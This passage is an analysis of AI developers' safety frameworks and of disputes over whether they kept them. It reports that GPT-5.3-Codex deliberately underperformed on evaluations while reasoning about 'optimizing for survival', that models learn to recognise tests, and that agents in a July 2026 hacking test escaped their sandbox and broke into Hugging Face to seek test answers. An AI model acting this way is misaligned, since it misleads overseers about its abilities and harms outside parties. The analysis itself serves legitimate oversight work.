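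METR applied this remedy in January 2026, and its intervals for recent models became much narrower. It enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and roughly doubled the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The improvement did not last long, because a test also needs tasks that the model fails, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

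As models approach the limit of a test, analysts' choices also affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. On the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

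### Errors that more tasks leave in place

The formula assumes that the developer is measuring the right thing and only needs more measurements. If the measurement is biased, a larger test makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

Testers may fail to draw out a model's best performance, which researchers call weak elicitation. In the example, suppose better prompts would raise the model's true success rate from 54% to 65%. A developer that ran 265 tasks with the poor prompts would conclude with great confidence that the model was below the threshold. Refusals can have the same effect. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, declined to answer 30% of the time, which lowered its score. OpenAI sensibly errs on the side of caution by counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

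A harder problem is that the model may detect that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and reported that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Adding more questions would not solve this problem, because the model could underperform on those too.

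Other kinds of evidence can help. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not holding back. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident in its results. But these methods depend on access that only the developer can grant, and they may stop working. In its report on Sol, METR warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

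Even if a model tries its hardest, the test may use the wrong tasks. Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxies (easier or safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one). OpenAI used three to test GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity abilities: puzzles that require breaking into a system, known flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. It concedes that none of them includes a well-defended target where the attacker might be detected. The model did well on all three, but when the security company Irregular gave it longer scenarios that required planning and recovering from setbacks, it didn't solve any.

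A proxy can therefore exaggerate the danger as well as hide it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, because automatic scoring favours neat tasks over messy ones. He cites OpenAI's internal data for June to October 2026, in which the length of real tasks that its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR's November update partly supports him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful.

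### Who should get the benefit of the doubt

The developers are right that current tests are often too immature to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a reason to be uncertain, but a developer needs some further reason to resolve the uncertainty in its own favour and treat the model as below the threshold.

On the 50-task test, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold if it solves 23 tasks or fewer, and above it if it solves 37 or more. A score from 24 to 36 supports neither conclusion, so the developer needs a default for those scores. A model that would solve 62% of all such tasks is slightly past the threshold. It would go without safeguards about 19 times out of 20 if they apply only when the test shows that a model is above the threshold, but less than once in 50 if they apply unless the test shows that it is below.

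Under the second rule, the precautionary default, a model that really is below the threshold, at 54%, would still have to carry the safeguards about five times out of six. Those safeguards can do harm. OpenAI points out that defenders need the same cybersecurity skills as attackers, so a filter that blocks criminals may also hinder the people repairing security flaws. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait.

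For risks as large as the ones these frameworks address, the case for precaution is still the stronger one. A needless safeguard costs the developer and its customers money and inconveniences them, but the developer can remove it once better evidence arrives, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. The default also affects how hard the developer looks for that evidence. If it can go without safeguards when test results are unclear, it benefits from vague tests, but under the precautionary default it has to pay for better tests before it can remove the safeguards.

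Direct testimony also indicates that developers feel pressure to resolve doubts in their own favor. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting otherwise could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders can't easily check that. A default fixed beforehand would reduce the influence of such pressure.

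### The precautionary default in use

Developers have already adopted this default, which makes it difficult for them to call it unworkable. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. The misuse safeguards are aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons, and they include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

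OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that field. The model was also the first to reach the scores OpenAI had set in advance on all three of its proxy tests. OpenAI considers such scores "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. It applied safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model was High, though critics later disputed whether it had applied all the safeguards its framework required.

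These cases show that a developer can act while the science is still uncertain. But neither company has made a general promise to do so, so we can't conclude that either will do it again.

Developers may be reluctant to adopt a precautionary default because of its cost. Anthropic says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable expense, but may not be able to do the same at higher levels. At OpenAI's Critical level, where development has to halt, a precautionary default would mean stopping work on a model that might turn out to be harmless. The default is easiest to accept when safeguards are cheap, but the most dangerous models are likely to need expensive ones.

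### What counts as ruling out

Even a developer that promised to apply safeguards unless it could rule the threshold out would still decide how much evidence is enough, including what level of confidence to require. In the example, 27 successes out of 50 do not rule out the threshold at 95% confidence, but a developer that accepts about 80% confidence that the true rate is below 60% could declare it ruled out. That developer and one that requires 95% confidence would both have kept the promise as they understood it.

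OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, was not High because it did not operate consistently enough. OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench, which uses flaws in web applications. The older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges, so the gap is about one challenge and could easily be chance. OpenAI had other grounds for treating the models differently, notably that the newer model completed 80% of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the older one. Still, if OpenAI relied mainly on CVE-Bench to decide that the older model was not High, it based that decision on a very small difference.

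The developer also decides which evidence to trust. In the same system card, OpenAI says it can rule out High in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex. It cites two tests, one of reproducing changes to OpenAI's code and one of diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model did no better than its predecessors on either, which is some evidence that it had not improved greatly. But 20 problems is a small sample, and Apollo had found that this model sometimes deliberately underperformed on other questions. Apollo also noted that the model's growing skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. A cautious reviewer could accept OpenAI's conclusion but find "rule out" too strong.

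Anthropic may face this question soon. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which claims that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress. If the estimate is even roughly right, nobody could say with confidence that the company is below the threshold. A precautionary default would require the safeguards because of that uncertainty, but under Anthropic's clause they depend on whether the company determines that the threshold has been met.

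### Whether the law should choose the tests

Lawmakers could reduce developers' discretion by specifying the tests and the level of confidence themselves. The AI policy writer Dean Ball has argued against this. According to Gallagher, Ball considers it arguably a strength of California's SB 53 that the law doesn't prescribe in detail what a framework must contain. Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead in setting them.

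The history of the tests supports him. If California had written the quick biology tests of 2023 into law, developers would still have to run them, even though the tests no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. METR can barely replace its sets of tasks fast enough, and a legislature takes far longer to amend a statute.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that the companies bound by them shouldn't either. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where an independent expert body sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. No such institution exists yet for AI, though Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar, in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to develop the technical methods.

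Ball's argument is good against writing particular tests into law. It is much weaker against requiring a developer to say, before it tests a model, what it will do if the results are inconclusive and how confident it must be to rule out a threshold. Both statements would still apply after a benchmark became obsolete, and the developer could still choose the tests.

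## What happens when a number replaces judgment

The obvious remedy for a judgment clause is a numerical trigger, a promise whose condition is a stated score on a stated test. R then means only that the score crossed the limit, so a critic doesn't have to prove what the model can do or what the developer thinks of it. xAI adopted such a trigger in August 2025 and dropped it ten months later. During those ten months, it released two models with reported scores over the limit.

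### The limit and the first model to exceed it

In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and have a "dishonesty rate" below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI used MASK to assess the risk of losing control of a model, because deceptive models are harder to control.

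MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester gives the model a reason to lie and records its answer, then asks separately what the model believes and compares the two. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

Six days after publishing the framework, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. It announced the model on 28 August, and several popular coding tools offered it for free, according to TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1*. xAI said in the announcement that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic", so people were already using it at about the time xAI published the limit.

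An advantage of a numerical trigger is that anyone could compare two short public documents and see that the model was over the limit. Under OpenAI's section 2.3, the same score would have been one piece of evidence for the company to weigh.

According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. But xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) mentions neither the limit nor the framework. In the card, xAI first explained that it ran most of its usual tests because people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot. It later wrote that the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general-purpose assistant. That is a judgment about the risk, and the limit was supposed to make such a judgment unnecessary.

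*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary from soon after the release, points out that xAI had attached no condition about a model's capabilities or use to the limit. It also questions what analysis of loss-of-control risk would exclude coding agents. Gallagher argues that the risk may even be greater for them, which is plausible because they act on a computer as well as answer questions.

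xAI has a better defence than the one in its model card. At the end of the framework, it wrote that for a "particular modality and/or type of release", the benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A coding model could count as a type of release. However, xAI did not cite this passage or weigh any benefits in the card. Its example in the framework was also much narrower: giving a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted parties who would use it for defence.

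On the natural reading, xAI broke its own limit. But the passage on benefits weakens that limit by adding an exception, so the commitment is roughly "we will not deploy a model that lies half the time or more, unless we judge that the benefits outweigh the risk". xAI therefore still uses its own judgment to decide when the number applies, although the number was meant to replace that judgment.

### The models that followed

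The later model cards show other ways in which a precise limit can leave room for dispute.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
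| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | 7 April 2026 | Not reported | Unknown |

Grok 4 Fast is a general-purpose model, so xAI could not have excused its score by saying that the model was only for coding. Users could run it with or without reasoning, and without reasoning it scored well over the limit. The framework doesn't settle whether the limit applies to each mode, so xAI might reply that it applies to the model as a whole, or to its main mode. A stricter reader would count anything xAI offers customers as a deployment.

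xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also casts doubt on a factual claim in the framework. xAI had written there that it uses the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, to tell its models not to deceive users. In one part of the card, xAI wrote that it had put this safeguard into Grok 4 Fast. In another, it wrote that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction of the kind. Both statements cannot be true. If the second is correct, what xAI said in the framework was false for this model, whatever one thinks of the limit.

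Gallagher reports an honesty rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, but xAI's card shows that 49% is the model's dishonesty rate. On xAI's definition, an honesty rate of 49% would mean the model lied 51% of the time and exceeded the limit. Its actual dishonesty rate was below the limit by about one percentage point.

xAI's limit had legal significance by the time the company released Grok 4.20. In the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 30 December, xAI (2025) kept the limit and wrote that the document complied with California's SB 53, which took effect two days later. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, 2026) then reported a much better rate of 27%, but on "a modified version" of MASK, and it didn't explain what xAI had changed. xAI gave no score for the version in which several agents work together, because the instructions MASK needs to give the model interfere with those of the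 individual agents. This is a sensible technical reason, but xAI still deployed that version without showing that it met the limit, and the framework contains no rule for a model that the test doesn't fit.

xAI's limit on biology and chemistry was harder to check from the start. The company measured it on an internal set of questions that outsiders couldn't run. The critic noted that xAI had not even reported whether it met this limit. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI did publish the share of restricted requests that got past its filter: 3% for biology and none for chemistry. When the requests included an attempt to trick the filter, the shares rose to 20% and 12%. These figures are not a clear breach of the 1-in-20 limit, because the model might still refuse a request that the filter misses. xAI also never specified whether the limit covered attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone trying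 to make a weapon would presumably attempt this, so the omission matters a great deal.

### What a passing score is worth

Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under xAI's limit of 50%, but a score just below or above the limit doesn't show whether the model was safe or dangerous. xAI gave no reason for choosing 50%. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, so the model could easily have scored above the limit on a second set of similar questions. This doesn't affect whether xAI kept its promise, which concerned the score itself, but it makes the result less reassuring. Grok 4 had scored 43%, so xAI's models had become less honest by its own measure, yet its promise still allowed it to deploy the new one.

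A more basic objection is that MASK is the wrong test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the risk that an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own on a disastrous scale.

xAI could answer that deception makes any AI system harder to control, which is why it chose the test. But if lying on MASK is a good sign of that danger, a model that lies on 49% of the questions should worry xAI. If it is a poor sign, passing the test shows little.

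A score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the danger. When Grok 4.20 did much better than Grok 4, xAI suggested in the model card that the improvement might come from the model following instructions better. Following instructions isn't the same as being honest, and a model that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones. xAI reported in the same card that Grok 4.20 had become more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse.

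A number makes a commitment easier to check without making it a better measure of risk. A developer under pressure to publish something definite may choose a test because it is cheap and available. Critics can then prove a breach that matters little, even if the commitment sets no limit on a more serious danger.

### Pressure on the people who measure

A fixed consequence also gives the developer a reason to want a particular result. Karnofsky described pressure to clear Anthropic's models under a policy with an equally firm consequence, though that policy relied on capability thresholds rather than a single score.

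This pressure can affect a result even if nobody lies. Testers choose which prompts to use, how long to keep trying to improve a model's performance, how to handle refusals, and when they have enough evidence. Each choice may be defensible, but testers who know that one result could halt the company's main product may look harder for flaws in the tests that produce it.

xAI's results show how much one choice can matter. When xAI added a short instruction to tell the truth, Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without it. A developer that wanted a better score could run the test with that instruction and then sell the model to businesses that write their own. xAI did not do this. It reported the worse figures as its main result and recommended that customers add the instruction. But its framework didn't specify which prompt to use, so it would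 not have ruled out the more flattering method.

A numerical limit may even increase the pressure to adjust results, because testers know exactly how far a result has to move to meet it. There is no evidence that xAI adjusted anything to get Grok 4.1 Thinking to 49%. But a company that runs its own test and gets a result one point under its own limit can't expect outsiders to trust it completely.

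Karnofsky's admission that the pressure existed deserves more weight than his assurance that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls. The admission is credible because he had little to gain by saying that a policy he helped to write had created bad incentives. Someone inside the company would be expected to give the assurance whether or not it was true. Anthropic's precautionary use of its ASL-3 safeguards supports him, but those safeguards were a burden the company could bear. Outsiders have not seen how it would decide a doubtful case if caution meant a long pause.

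The pressure also comes from outside the company. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety would have to behave like any other or lose the resources that keep it at the frontier. Hermle and Leicht predicted that developers would discard their policies once these became inconvenient.

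One response is to have someone else run the test. Another is to make the consequence less severe, which gives the developer less reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. Anthropic did something close to the second in February 2026. Without an automatic pause, it can more freely admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission also obliges it to do less.

### What Anthropic removed

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, it dropped that promise and split its measures into two lists: those it plans to take regardless of its competitors, and those it thinks the whole industry should take, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

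Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most clearly on the most dangerous capabilities. If a model could significantly help expert-backed teams create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even such teams are unlikely to misuse or steal it. This would probably require security at roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and to share policy recommendations with governments. It may do more, but an outsider could not call it a breach if Anthropic fell short of the industry recommendation.

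Some of the remaining promises are fairly firm. For models that could help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first version, which a reviewer can use for comparison. Anthropic also added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but promises to report whether it achieves them. It could therefore miss a goal without breaching a commitment, as long as it didn't conceal the failure.

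Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while others press ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. According to Gallagher, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

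This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause, and Anthropic could be right that such a pause would increase the overall risk. But Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It could also have kept the promise and added an exception for when a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. Karnofsky had suggested such an exception in his earlier writing on conditional commitments. Anthropic's current promise to delay does depend on its competitors, but it applies only in the narrow case where Anthropic has a significant lead.

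The rewrite was a breach only if Anthropic had already reached the point at which the old text required a pause. That is hard for an outsider to check, because Anthropic itself had difficulty telling whether models had crossed its thresholds.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Mowshowitz makes the same objection. In Habryka's view, a pause under the old policy depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came, because they would change the policy if they didn't.

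This extends the problem of judgment clauses to every voluntary framework. "If R, then S" becomes "if R, then S, unless we have changed our minds", even when the commitment uses a perfectly clear number.

Habryka also objects to what people were told. He says Anthropic employees assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold it to account. Karnofsky replies that he always expected major changes, because this was a new kind of policy, and that he saw voluntary commitments mainly as a route to regulation. He has also seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Habryka answers that if Anthropic's promise had always depended on what other companies did, the policy could have said so.

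Habryka has the better argument on that last point. A reader of the old text would have expected Anthropic to refine its tests and safeguards, but would not have guessed that the pause itself was provisional. His broader claim goes too far, though. A tenancy that the landlord can end with two months' notice still binds the landlord for those two months. A framework similarly binds its developer until the developer changes it, and changing it in public has a downside for the developer. The promise is worth less the more quickly and quietly the developer can get out of it.

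### Rules for changing a framework

xAI got out of its limit quietly. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped the MASK limit and put no other number in its place. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which is close to OpenAI's wording in section 2.3. xAI still runs the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, includes a MASK result that the company corrected five days later. But under the new framework, no particular score prevents xAI from deploying a model.

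The change may be an improvement in some respects. The new framework covers the manipulation of people and requires xAI to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and MASK was a poor basis for a limit. But xAI did not explain in the document why it had removed the limit. Stelling and colleagues had already criticised developers for weakening commitments without explanation in their study for SaferAI. xAI had also previously made it optional to notify law enforcement, and in its 2026 list of incident responses it promises to send reports to the authorities only where the law requires it.

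SB 53 partly addresses this problem. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI removed its only numerical limit on loss-of-control risk, which is hard to call immaterial, so it had to publish a justification by the end of July. Whether a developer published one is a question of fact that a reviewer can answer without assessing any model.

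However, the law does not require a good reason, and it lets the developer make the change before explaining it. As Gallagher points out, nothing in the current laws prevents a developer from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient. The rule also applies only to the framework that a developer publishes under the law. That excludes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so SB 53 did not require the company to justify dropping the pause, although it did give its reasons at length.

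A stricter rule could require the developer to publish a weaker version, with reasons, some weeks before it took effect, and to apply the old version to any model it had already begun to test. Developers would object that they need to replace bad tests quickly, and the MASK limit shows that some tests deserve replacing. The rule could meet this objection by delaying only the changes that weaken a commitment and letting developers strengthen one at once. Someone would still have to decide which changes weaken it, since a new framework may be stricter on one risk and looser on another. For numerical triggers, a default would settle most cases: removing a limit would count as weakening the framework unless the developer replaced it with another limit on the same risk.

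## How disputed determinations have played out

Critics of xAI could compare a published score with a published limit. In four other disputes in 2026, critics had to argue over words such as "material" and "hardened", or over something the developer had left out. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies follow their own safety policies, took part in all four. Gallagher wrote her survey of broken commitments for the Midas Project, so the organisation is both a party to these disputes and a source on them. Its readings therefore need checking against the frameworks.

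### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that works against its developer, for instance by sabotaging research, not a user who misuses it. The requirement appears in a table with separate columns for risks and safeguards. Only the risk column mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI warns there that a model able to bypass its controls could, "in conjunction with" this ability, undermine the company's efforts to track all other risks.

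OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In the system card, OpenAI described a system that monitored its own staff's use of the coding tool. It admitted that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment (its assessment of whether safeguards are good enough), because the system reviewed the model's actions too late to prevent harm. OpenAI claimed that the standard did not apply, rather than that it had met the standard.

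The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone triggered the requirement. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

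OpenAI answered in the system card itself that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Two other passages in the framework help decide between these readings. In one, OpenAI lists the arguments it might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI would thus make the argument about autonomy in a Safeguards Report, where the Safety Advisory Group could test it, rather than use it as a reason to skip the report.

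In the other passage, OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any category. If that requirement covers every High model, the critics are right. If it covers only High models that also have long-range autonomy, it already includes the rule OpenAI says it intended, and the separate requirement in the cybersecurity row adds very little. The critics' reading is better because it gives each passage a purpose.

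At least one outsider also read the text this way before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of reaching High in cybersecurity, but added the word "probably", which gives a little support to OpenAI's claim that the text is ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence about autonomy was mixed. The model had solved none of Irregular's long scenarios, but OpenAI wrote in the same system card that results on its simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy, though it conceded that it had no robust test for this and so could not rule it out. It had been more cautious about cybersecurity, where it treated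 the model as High because it could not rule out that level of capability.

Drafts and minutes from early 2025 could show whether OpenAI intended the narrower rule. They would be better evidence about OpenAI's honesty than about what the commitment meant, because outsiders had only the published text. No document could settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, since nobody had a good way to measure it. A reviewer would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff used the model, because the framework doesn't define "large-scale".

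OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework, but it does not appear to have published that version yet. In February, a representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. The office's silence would therefore not mean that it had cleared OpenAI.

Anyone pursuing the case under SB 53 would first have to establish which document counted as OpenAI's legal framework in February. Nolan's article called the Preparedness Framework's commitments legally binding, but OpenAI published its separate governance framework for that law in May.

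### Gemini 3 Deep Think and a "material" increase

Google DeepMind promises a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version then in force, promises a further assessment for later versions of the same model if there are "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This wording does not oblige the company to publish what it finds.

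On 12 February, Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that uses far more computation on each question. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and the ARC Prize Foundation verified the result. Calvin asked publicly whether he had missed the system card.

Gallagher compares the new score with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% and treats the difference as plainly material. But Gemini 3 Pro is the ordinary model, and the new score comes from the more expensive Deep Think mode. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* records that an earlier preview of Deep Think had already reached 45.1%, at 100 times the cost of the ordinary model. The new score is about 40 percentage points above that preview's, compared with 54 above Gemini 3 Pro's.

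The increase should be measured from whatever Google last assessed. If the assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) didn't include the Deep Think mode, 31.1% is the fairer baseline. Even the smaller increase nearly doubled the score, so it is hard to call either one immaterial.

Google's explanation changed under questioning. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on Google's next model, reports the company's corrected position that the improvement did not technically trigger any duty under the framework, but that Google had done extra safety testing and would share it shortly.

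The clause does not limit "performance" to performance relevant to the risks in Google's framework, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Google could defend its position by arguing that this limit is implied, since solving abstract puzzles is not dangerous in itself. But the limit would partly defeat the clause's purpose. Google needs the further assessment to find out whether a general improvement has also made the model more dangerous, so it can't skip the assessment by assuming that it hasn't. Google also announced a very high rating for the upgrade in competitive programming, a skill much closer to hacking and AI research than puzzles are.

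A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on this new model, which the timing suggests but doesn't prove. If she is right, the size of the increase might not matter, because the first release of a new frontier model requires an assessment. Google could reply that 3.1 is only a later version of Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, is consistent with that reply, since it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach.

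Google could settle most of this dispute by disclosing which model users were reaching on 12 February, when it ran the additional tests, and what those tests covered. If it tested for the risks in its framework before the launch, it kept its promise, even though it denied that the promise applied. If it tested only afterwards, or checked only for ordinary offensive content, whether it broke its promise would depend on the meaning of "material".

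Google has since revised the text around the clause. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the changes, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, introduces "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new model version has improved enough to matter. Google still decides what is material, but a reviewer of the next disputed upgrade could at least ask to see this assessment and check its date.

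### The attack on Hugging Face and the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two tests for Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets the zero-day test if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It meets the novel-attack test if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets, from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". If a model meets either test, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Another section requires additional safeguards during development even for models that are only "forecasted to reach" Critical.

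In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which take actions on a computer, and intended to keep them off the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied their code packages, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (processes that handle its datasets). They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

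In the public debate, people have often confused the models that attacked Hugging Face with Astra, the model that OpenAI later rated Critical. The dates below come mainly from the running notice that OpenAI (2026) opened on 21 July and from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event or statement | Model concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol |
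| 19 July | Agents gain control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra |
| 25 July | Critics say that the attack appears to meet the Critical definition | The models that attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | OpenAI says that no model planned for upcoming release exploited Hugging Face | The research model |
| 7 August | OpenAI determines that a model may have Critical cyber capability | Astra |
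| 1 September | OpenAI designates a model as Critical | Astra |

OpenAI describes the attack and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The model involved on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. The 1 September designation is therefore not an admission that the model behind the July attack was Critical, but it does not refute the critics' claim that it was.

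Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes those critics and was published four days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition supported the same conclusion. But he doubted whether the exploits covered "all severity levels", since the definition might require a flaw that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

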